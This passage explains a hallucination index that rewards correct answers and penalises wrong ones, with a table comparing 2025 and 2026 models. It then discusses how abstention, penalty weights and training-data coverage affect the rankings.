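The hallucination rate, H, is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right, not among all its answers. If A is accuracy, the model answers H(1 − A) of all questions wrongly, and the index is 100 × (A − H(1 − A)).

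When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that abstained every time would have come fourth. Scores are far higher in late 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists an index of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The table combines the published scores with values calculated from Artificial Analysis' formulas, assuming the formulas have not changed. All figures except the index are percentages.

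| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 49 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 64 | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 26 | −6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 39 | 49 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | 22 | about 69 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did, but its hallucination rate is higher. It answers many more questions correctly, and it still answers about two thirds of the rest wrongly instead of abstaining. Most of the improvement in its index therefore comes from answering more questions correctly. Which model hallucinates less depends on whether one measures wrong answers as a share of all questions or only of those the model didn't answer correctly.

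Gemini 4 Carbon seems to be better at abstaining. Its accuracy is not among the top three, which range from 66% to 68%, so it answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly. With an index of 54, it can get no more than about 12% wrong, roughly half as many as Fable 5.1. Small gaps between models mean less, because Fable 5.1's own index was 43 in an earlier version of the list and is now 46, a bigger difference than the gap between it and Opus 5.5.

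A low hallucination rate on its own is weak evidence of knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the earlier list, at 1%, so it must have abstained on nearly everything it didn't know. The ranking also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Of the 2025 models, Claude 4.1 Opus scores higher than Claude 4.5 Haiku when the penalty is one point per wrong answer, but Haiku scores higher when the penalty exceeds about 2.1 points. Someone who uses a model for medical or legal facts might reasonably want a penalty at least that high.

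These scores do not measure how models answer questions about time when the answers were not in their training data. Jackson and colleagues took the questions from published sources, and fewer than 2% depended on information that first became public in 2025, so a model released in late 2026 could have been trained on nearly all the answers. No comparable index seems to exist for questions about dated or recent events, where a model has to determine whether what it learned in training is still true.
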